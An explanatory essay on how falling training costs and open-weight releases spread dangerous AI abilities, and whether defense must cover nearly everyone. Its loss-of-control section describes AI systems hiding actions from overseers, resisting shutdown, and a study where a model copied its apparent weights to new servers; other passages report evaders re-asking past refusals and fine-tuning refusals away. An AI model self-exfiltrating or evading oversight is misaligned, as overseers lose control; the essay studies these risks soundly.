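# Falling costs of dangerous AI and the number of actors a defense regime must cover

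## The argument from cheap AI to universal control

Training an AI model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and newer methods need less arithmetic to reach the same result. An ability that only a few large companies can afford today therefore becomes affordable for smaller firms, then for university groups, and perhaps eventually for individuals. This is good news for uses such as translation and programming help, but a small number of abilities could help someone kill many people or disable the systems they depend on. If those get cheaper too, rules for a few companies protect the public only until other people can afford the same abilities. Some writers conclude that a lasting defense would have to watch or restrict nearly everyone. Others think that rules for a few developers or suppliers can be enough, or that societies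 can prepare well enough to live with the spread of these abilities.

The argument has roots outside AI. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and argued that only very thorough surveillance could keep such a world intact. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, asked the corresponding question about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modeled how falling training costs spread an ability from the largest spenders to everyone else.

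### What it takes to make and run a model

Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model, the upper end of what OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch by late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. During training, the company's computers run an immense number of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The expensive part is pre-training, a first stage that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which they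 count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly an addition or a multiplication of two numbers). GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. If that much compute cost $100 million, each dollar would buy 10¹⁷ operations.

At the end, the company owns a file of weights that cost $100 million to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. If the company keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, it can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. If it releases an open-weight model, meaning it publishes the file for anyone to download, it cannot take the file back.

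After pre-training a model and before selling it, developers use post-training to add or sharpen abilities. They show the model worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Post-training takes much less compute than pre-training. Developers also use it, among other methods, to teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

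Using the finished model is called inference. The hardware does arithmetic with the weights to answer a user's question. Users pay for each use, either by hardware time or by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training is paid for only once, so a person who gets hold of the $100 million file needs only enough hardware to run it.

A newcomer who has to train a model from scratch may not have to pay the original cost either. The fixed-capability cost is the cost, at a given date, of training a model that reaches a stated level of ability. If that cost halved every year, matching the $100 million model would cost about $98,000 after ten years. If it fell to a tenth every year, matching the model would cost $100,000 after three. Both rates are only illustrations, but they show how much the future cost depends on the actual rate.

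### Three kinds of danger

Defense should focus on dangerous systems, because model weights do no harm on their own. A dangerous system is a model together with the hardware, money, people and materials that someone needs to cause mass harm with it or to lose control of it. A capable actor is a person or organization that could assemble such a system, whether or not it wants to. Pilz and colleagues give three examples of dangerous abilities that future models might have: designing biological weapons, exploiting security flaws in software, and evading human control. These call for quite different amounts of skill and equipment.

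When a person misuses a model to make a weapon, the person does the physical work, while the model explains procedures and helps to work out why an experiment failed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Answering one person's questions takes little computing power. The larger requirements are laboratory equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures by hand. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, experts had not settled how much these requirements still held novices back.

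In an AI-run cyberattack, the model does most of the work as an agent, which means it has software around it that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer over many steps with little supervision. Someone picks a target, and the agent looks for a flaw, writes code to exploit it and moves through the network. The attacker needs no laboratory or regulated material. The attack may need a lot of inference, though, because running an agent for days, or hundreds of agents at once, takes far more hardware than a conversation does. Human skill still mattered in late 2025. That November, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that had run from start to finish without people.

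Unlike the other dangers, loss of control doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Such a system would need the ability to hide its actions from its overseers, carry out long plans, and keep running when people try to shut it down, for instance by copying its weights to other machines. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against its operators' wishes, which training can produce by accident, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

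Bengio and colleagues collected laboratory evidence of some of the abilities an AI would need to operate outside its owner's control. In one study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own weights, and it copied them to new servers. But models at the time could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Experts disagree sharply about where this leads. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never develop or that monitoring will catch the behavior in time. A count of capable actors must include careless companies as well as malicious ones. The requirements are the skill to train or deploy the system and enough hardware for the system to keep running after it leaves its owner's machines.

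### A short list, or nearly everyone

A targeted regime is a set of rules and monitoring that applies to a short list of developers, suppliers or sites. An example is a law that covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at a time when that much compute costs $100 million. The regulator knows which companies are covered. Each company tests its new models for dangerous abilities before release, reports worrying results and protects its weights from theft, while the regulator monitors large deployments and intervenes if a model causes harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest such measures for the largest spenders on compute, and expect them to address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

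The short list can consist of the parties that control any chokepoint, a step that many actors depend on and few perform, whether or not those parties develop AI. In Bostrom's example from biology, governments could leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

Near-universal coverage means rules and monitoring that reach almost every person or device able to build or run a dangerous system. Bostrom also describes how intensive this could become. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted sound and video to the cloud, where AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer in a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer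 or send the police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. He is not straightforwardly recommending the system, since he treats it as an open question whether technology will ever make the world so vulnerable and warns that the same apparatus could protect a despotic regime from rebellion.

A version for AI alone could monitor much less of people's lives, perhaps only what runs on every sufficiently powerful computer. It would still have to reach nearly all of those computers, and their number depends on what the dangerous system requires. As long as training costs $100 million and the weights are kept secure, a short list covers every capable actor. The two kinds of regime differ only as the number of capable actors grows.

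### The five premises

Laid out in order, the argument for near-universal coverage has five premises:

1. The cost of obtaining a dangerous ability keeps falling.
2. Once the model is cheap, nothing else needed for a catastrophe stays scarce.
3. Defenses do not catch up during the head start, the time between the first appearance of the ability and its wide availability.
4. Among many capable actors, some will act.
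5. Only near-universal coverage can stop them.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, and what a government ought to do depends a good deal on which one fails.

"Obtaining" in premise 1 includes routes other than training. Someone who cannot spend $100 million can wait for the fixed-capability cost to drop, download weights that a developer has published, or steal them. If all of these routes stayed expensive or closed, only a handful of companies and states would remain capable, and a targeted regime could keep working indefinitely. If training stayed expensive but weights leaked or developers published them, a regime would have to concentrate on security and release decisions instead.

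Premise 2 fails if the model becomes cheap but something else needed for an attack stays expensive. That might be made-to-order DNA for a weapon, or a data center large enough to run hundreds of agents for a cyberattack. Governments could then guard that item and worry less about who has the model. Bostrom accepts that restricting materials is an excellent answer to some threats. It doesn't help when the ingredients are already everywhere, as with the glass and metal in the imaginary bomb.

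In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the head start in premise 3 a "critical period", when the leading developers have the ability and hardly anyone else does. Developers could use this period to build defensive tools, for example by having their strongest models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If this worked, the ability could spread and do only tolerable damage, and restricting everyone would be unnecessary. Heim and Pilz add that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that defenders would fail even with a better model.

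Premise 4 depends mainly on the number of actors. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. At exactly one in a million, a group of ten capable actors almost certainly contains no such person, while a group of ten million would contain about ten. The premise would fail if such people hardly ever had the patience and competence to assemble a dangerous system. Ordinary policing might then be enough even if many people had the means. For loss of control, the premise requires only that someone among the many actors be careless, not malicious.

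A reader can accept the argument so far and still reject premise 5, because a few chip suppliers, or the few developers who publish weights, may still control the many actors' access to the ability. Near-universal coverage might also be insufficient. If the surveillance missed even a few of the people it had to catch, and one of them was enough to cause a catastrophe, it would not provide the safety that justified it. The remaining hope would be to stop anyone from creating the ability, or to find a defense after all.

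The premises must also all hold for the same danger. Cyberattacks are a natural example for premise 2, since the attacker needs little besides computers, and biological weapons are one for premise 3, since a cure may be much harder to design than a pathogen. Someone who supports premise 2 with cyberattacks and premise 3 with biological weapons has not yet shown that either danger calls for universal control.

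## How fast the cost of training a given capability falls

Hardly anyone disputes that training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper, but people disagree a great deal about how fast. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability shrinks by anywhere from 3 to 60 times a year. If the price of compute stayed constant, the cost of training a model that takes $100 million today would fall to $1 million in about four years at the slowest rate and about one year at the fastest.

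### Where the savings come from

Pilz and colleagues break the cost of training into two conversions. A developer turns money into arithmetic operations, and then turns operations into performance, by which they mean something directly measurable, such as the share of test photographs that a model labels correctly. If *i* is the developer's spending, *f*ₕ the first conversion and *f*ₐ the second, the performance *p* of the finished model is

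*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips improve *f*ₕ, because a dollar buys more operations. Better methods improve *f*ₐ, because the same number of operations gives a better model. Suppose that *i* dollars are just enough to reach some performance *p* this year. Next year the same *i* dollars buy more operations and each operation goes further, so a developer who spent *i* again would overshoot *p*. A developer who wants only *p* can spend less. This is the access effect: the price of a fixed performance falls, and people with smaller budgets can afford it. (A developer who goes on spending *i* gets a better model instead, which is the performance effect.)

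The access effect can be quantified by assuming that both improvements continue at steady rates. If each year a dollar buys *h* times as many operations and better methods need *a* times fewer operations for the same result, the cost after *t* years is the original cost divided by (*h* × *a*)ᵗ.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used to test image recognition. Training a model to label 93 percent of the test images correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Improvements in hardware and methods together cut the cost 200-fold in four years, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

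Performance rises smoothly, but specific abilities can appear abruptly, so a particular dangerous ability may suddenly become affordable even if the price of performance falls steadily.

The hardware rate is the less controversial of the two. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4 times a year. *Trends in AI*, a statistics page that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the rate at 1.49 times a year since 2023. Over that more recent period, performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With hardware progress alone, the cost of training a $100 million model would take between eleven and fourteen years to fall to $1 million, so how fast the cost falls depends almost entirely on the other rate.

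### Three times, six times or sixty times a year

The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier Epoch AI study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several such estimates, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, so the yearly figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3 times. The data also stop in 2023, before developers had learned to get large gains from post-training, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. People still cite it, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relied on a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6 times.

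Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times. They had to get around an awkward fact about benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models: most become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, and then related each model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

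*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the increase in capability, *C*, for each unit increase in log *F*, where *F* is training compute, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average across families of models that Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *C* is held constant, that rise allows log *F* to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since these are natural logarithms, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of *e*^1.77, or about 6.

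The result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from twelve models in three families. The central estimates for the three families are 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the third family was so different. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

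The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. The post uses the simplest method of the three. For a given score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the factor by which the compute needed to reach that score falls each year. A weighted average across scores gives a factor of about 60, and the median is 16. The post's overall guess is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

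The slopes behind that average vary widely. At one capability level, the saving is about 30,000 times a year because xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach that level, used an enormous amount of compute, and a competitor reached it about a week later with much less. That gap does not reflect a tenfold improvement discovered within the week. At the level nearest to GPT-4, the closest case to the $100 million example, the slope is 8.6 times a year. The median is a much safer summary of these data than the 60 in the title, and it is still well above 3.

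### Leaders and imitators

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how much the leading developers' methods had improved, while MIRI tracked the lowest cost of matching an existing level of capability. MIRI's measure is the right one for estimating how many people will be able to afford a dangerous ability that already exists.

Imitators have an advantage over leaders because they know the capability is achievable, can often read how it was achieved, and can train on the output of the model they want to match, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of all these estimates, gives an early example: DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its parent model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the parent. For that reason, Ho and colleagues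 dropped the distilled models they could identify, while MIRI kept them in because developers will, by default, use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice suits estimates of how existing abilities spread, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how soon a small group could be the first to reach a new ability.

The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on which developers are counted. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and tracked the smallest amount of training compute that reached a modest score on one benchmark. That amount fell by a factor of 50 among ten major developers and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when smaller developers were included. A model first passed that score in January 2023, so the drop took at most about 26 months. The compute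 needed therefore fell by a factor of at least 6 a year for the major developers and at least about 60 a year for all developers.

The larger number is somewhat doubtful because it rests on the single most compute-efficient model among hundreds. An outlier is more likely than a typical model to have a wrong compute figure or to owe its score to training aimed at the test. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that the improvement shared by all developers was 7.5 times between the study's first and last periods, or three to four times a year.

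Benchmark tuning is a problem for all of these estimates. Developers tune new models for popular benchmarks, but they could not have tuned a 2023 model for a benchmark that didn't exist yet. If cheap models improve faster on benchmarks than on other tasks, the estimates will overstate the savings. No one knows by how much, but the effect could matter for dangerous capabilities, because a small developer's model that matches a leading model's benchmark scores may not match its skill at fixing a failed virology experiment.

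The estimated pace also depends on the level of ability being measured. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the estimate in an earlier image-recognition study could change by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the chosen threshold is easy or hard.

It is also unclear what counts as a method. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but Epoch AI remarks that the two designs don't look different enough for that. The review attributes much of the gain to better data, meaning text that developers have filtered, rewritten or generated with other models. Post-training has also contributed. Training models to reason at length before they answer reduced the training compute needed on some benchmarks roughly tenfold,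 though it shifts part of the cost from training to inference. Developers rarely disclose how much compute post-training takes, and none of the estimates accounts for it properly.

After going through all this, the review settles on 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

### Whether small developers get the same discount

All of the estimates so far assume that the same result takes *a* times fewer operations a year later, whatever the budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the earlier Epoch AI result, which implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

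First they took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, removed its improvements and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10 in total, and others from the literature added another factor of less than 10. Together these account for a factor of less than 100, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

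Gundlach and colleagues found much of the remaining gain by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced after 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. In 2022, developers corrected how they divide compute between a larger model and more data, which reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 and also mattered more at larger scales. Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and these two changes make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

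Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped large developers far more than small ones. A developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better methods over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. But 10¹⁶ FLOP costs only ten cents at GPT-4's price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, a group with $1 million could buy 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues find the large gains. Their result therefore gives little reason to think that a million-dollar developer misses out on those gains.

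The same work raises a more serious problem for the fast estimates, which can count the effect of larger training runs as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with size, the Epoch AI method would register steady progress for years, although nobody had improved the algorithms since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect numerically. One series of ever-larger modern models improves by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Anyone trying to match a 2026 model will already be using a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs will not lower their costs again.

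Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes the rest to better data, to engineering that fits a program to particular chips, and to changes such as longer reasoning that are hard to express as efficiency. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this fall might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data.

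He offers the breakdown as a guess and says he has no experience of training language models. The total is better evidence because it comes from comparing two actual prices for about the same ability. With hardware included, the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is slower than even the lowest of the three estimates would predict. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and savings may be larger for more capable models.

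Readers of the post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of more than forty inventions, and that one they skipped, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, is worth a factor of 2 by itself. Byrnes accepted some of this and raised his own estimate, which had been between 3 and 5, to 10. Epoch AI also objects that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions cover budgets up to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favored large scale, but suggests that this may be because developers had ever more compute and looked for methods that would exploit it. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might find more methods that help at small scale.

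For premise 1, it matters little whether a saving comes from algorithms or data, because a fall in cost from $43,000 to $73 saves a developer the same amount either way. Newcomers do need to be able to get the improvement, and nanochat's training text is a public dataset.

### From $100 million to $1 million

The formula from the start of the section gives a waiting time for each estimate. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 3, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A 100-fold fall, from $100 million to $1 million, then takes log 100 ÷ log 4.2, or 3.2 years. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates, including Byrnes's 30 percent for learning methods alone and Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10.

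| Yearly gain from methods and data | Yearly fall in cost, with hardware | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 times | 8.4 times | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 times | 14 times | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 60 times | 84 times | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The first and last rows are the least believable. The first leaves out data, some of which a newcomer can download, and the last depends on outliers. Nanochat and MIRI's slope at the GPT-4 level are the two measurements closest to a real price for a fixed ability. Nanochat implies five years to $1 million, and MIRI's slope implies a little under two. Two to five years is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and a regulator who has to plan for bad luck should use the lower end.

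A higher starting cost would not add much time before training becomes cheap. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, so the first model with some future dangerous ability may well cost $1 billion. The extra factor of ten adds 1.6 years if better methods cut costs by a factor of 3 each year, and 1.1 years if they cut costs by a factor of 6.

These sums cover only the compute for the final training run. They omit salaries, failed experiments and data purchases, and Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs need talented engineers as well as chips. If the compute cost of training a model falls from $100 million to $1 million, an organization will still spend well over $1 million in total to train it.

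### An expert-level AI scientist

The example starts from a model that exists. To estimate the starting cost of abilities that no model has yet, several forecasters have used a method from *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023). In this method, a hypothetical judge tries to tell a scientific paper written by a model from one written by a human expert. The better the model predicts human text, the more text the judge needs to read to tell them apart. Researchers have measured how prediction improves with training compute, so forecasters can estimate how much compute would make the judge need more text than a whole paper contains. A model that reached this point would, in theory, be as useful as the expert. With the methods of 2023, the estimate is about 10³⁵ FLOP, or ten billion times GPT-4's training compute.

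In one forecast on this basis, a leading company can afford such a model by the early 2030s, and a comparable one costs single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade. The forecast assumes that methods improve about threefold each year. The simple formula gives roughly the same date for the fall to single-digit millions. At GPT-4's price, 10³⁵ FLOP would have cost $10¹⁸ in 2023, thousands of times the world's yearly output. If that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, it reaches $5 million around 2041.

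But the forecast also assumes that hardware can improve by at most 250 times and methods by at most 10,000 times. Together, these ceilings limit the fall in price to a factor of 2.5 million, which would leave the price at $400 billion. Even if a dollar had bought a hundred times as many operations in 2023 as it did for GPT-4, the price would never drop below $4 billion, so the ceilings are inconsistent with a price in the single-digit millions.

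The starting figure is the bigger problem. Barnett explains in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the method gives an upper bound, since a model can be better than people at a task and still be easy to tell apart from them. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he centered his own estimate for AI that would transform the economy on 10³² FLOP with 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

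Models have since achieved a great deal with far less compute than the bound. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but that is still about a billion times below the bound. A perfect olympiad score doesn't make a model an expert scientist, and o3's success with virology protocols in 2025 is more relevant to weapons.

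If training a model to give that sort of expert help takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, it costs about $1 billion at GPT-4's price per FLOP. With gains of 3 to 6 times a year, the formula gives three to five years until $1 million is enough. A government that planned around 10³⁵ FLOP would think it had until about 2040.

### What could slow the fall

Physical limits on chips are unlikely to stop training costs from falling on this timescale. Even if hardware can improve only another 250-fold, reaching that limit would take 16 years at the present rate. Some software savings also have hard limits. As Byrnes notes, a developer cannot use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. But those limits apply to savings from engineering, and nobody knows of a comparable limit for learning methods or data.

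Slower growth in training budgets might do more to delay the fall in cost. If the advantages of the best methods appear only at large scale, developers need large training runs to discover them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a survey of past inventions which found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues infer that energy shortages, chip shortages or legal restrictions could substantially slow progress in methods. In that case, capping the largest companies' training budgets would also delay when small groups can afford the capabilities those companies have now. However, according to Epoch AI's review, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

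The trend could also speed up if AI systems take over AI research. The same review considers a runaway acceleration unlikely because limited compute would hold it back, but still gives a roughly 15 percent chance that efficiency rises about 100,000-fold within a year.

Mertens and colleagues find that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result, after adjusting for date. For small models, developers' private methods contributed about as much to the fall in required compute as the progress that everyone shared. They conclude that the technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. A newcomer without the private methods would see costs fall at roughly the rate in the 3-times row of the table, even if the best companies' costs fell much faster. How long this gap lasts depends on how well companies keep their secrets and how soon others have the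 same ideas.

Data may be the expense that falls most slowly, because its price does not fall with the price of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and reinforcement learning tasks, and Surge AI, which supplies such material, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Estimates based on the number of computing operations leave out this spending. If a capability depends on thousands of hours of work by paid specialists, a developer with cheap compute must also pay for that work or train on the answers of a model whose owner has already paid for it.

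## Open-weight models and how far they trail the best closed ones

The cost of training a given model falls from $100 million to $1 million in perhaps two to five years. Most people who want the model's abilities will not have to wait that long, because some developer will probably publish the weights of a model that has them. They can then download that model and pay only for the hardware to run it.

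A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. The best model anyone has ever published therefore sets a minimum for what everyone can do, and that minimum never goes down.

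A downloaded model keeps its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but that tendency is weak protection even if nobody trains it away. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, also Chinese and open-weight, refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when testers used it as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks.

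The floor rises only when someone publishes a better model. If every developer stopped publishing, today's open-weight models would stay in circulation, but newer abilities would spread only by other means, such as cheaper training or theft. As long as developers keep publishing, premise 1 depends less on the price of training than on the open-weight lag, which is the time between the first closed model at a given level of ability and the first open-weight model that matches it.

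### Two ways to measure the lag

One way to measure the lag is to look up, for each open-weight release, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag measured on release day is therefore the smallest it will be until a better open-weight model comes out.

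The other method is to pick a benchmark score and measure the time between when the first closed model reached it and when the first open one did. A researcher can repeat this for many scores on many benchmarks and average the results.

The two methods can give quite different answers from the same data. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) at 151.6. The first closed model at least as good as Kimi K2.6 is Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag is five months. But if the fixed score is GPT-5's, the lag is more than eight months, the time between GPT-5's release and Kimi K2.6's. Closed models improve in jumps, so an ability that GPT-5 only just had would have stayed exclusive to closed models for eight months, and one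 that needed a slightly better model for five.

The second method is a closer fit for premise 3, because a head start begins when an ability first appears. But its average leaves out gaps that haven't closed yet, because they have no end date until an open model reaches the same score. It also needs results for all the important models on each benchmark, and a missing model can shift a date by months.

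Looking backward avoids the problem of unfinished gaps, but it usually relies on a combined score, which hides that a model can be ahead in mathematics and well behind in programming. The scores are also imprecise: the 95 percent interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, its lag would be eight months, and at the top, no closed model would have been ahead of it at release. Some of this error probably shifts all the models' scores together, so comparisons are more reliable than the intervals suggest, but a difference of one month is still too small to mean much.

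### The lag in general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 points on its index. It repeated the measurement in May 2026 and found that the gap had averaged four months and 8 points since January.

CAISI gets longer lags. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, such that the model solves the task with probability

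*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The odds for GPT-5.5 are therefore about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 93 percent of the time. The closed model most like DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

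DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 79 percent. On PortBench, a private set that CAISI built to test translating programs from one language into another, they scored 44 and 60 percent. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick tests because the Chinese model did badly on them.

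Developers tune their models to public tests, which may explain part of why open-weight models lag further on private ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that a developer can do this simply by building practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. On their own set of tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. Private tests are also often harder, so they can show larger gaps between models. All the models in CAISI's table score at least 95 percent on its three public sets of competition mathematics, so those sets could not show a large gap even without tuning. It is hard to say how much of the longer lag comes from tuning and how much from the difficulty of the tests.

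GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did better in CAISI's evaluation. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On PortBench, however, it scored 42 percent, no better than DeepSeek's model. Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April, scored 80 percent.

### The lag in hacking

General scores matter less to a defense regime than abilities that could do great harm, and of these, researchers have measured hacking best. AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, in four grades of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million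 tokens per attempt. At every grade of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

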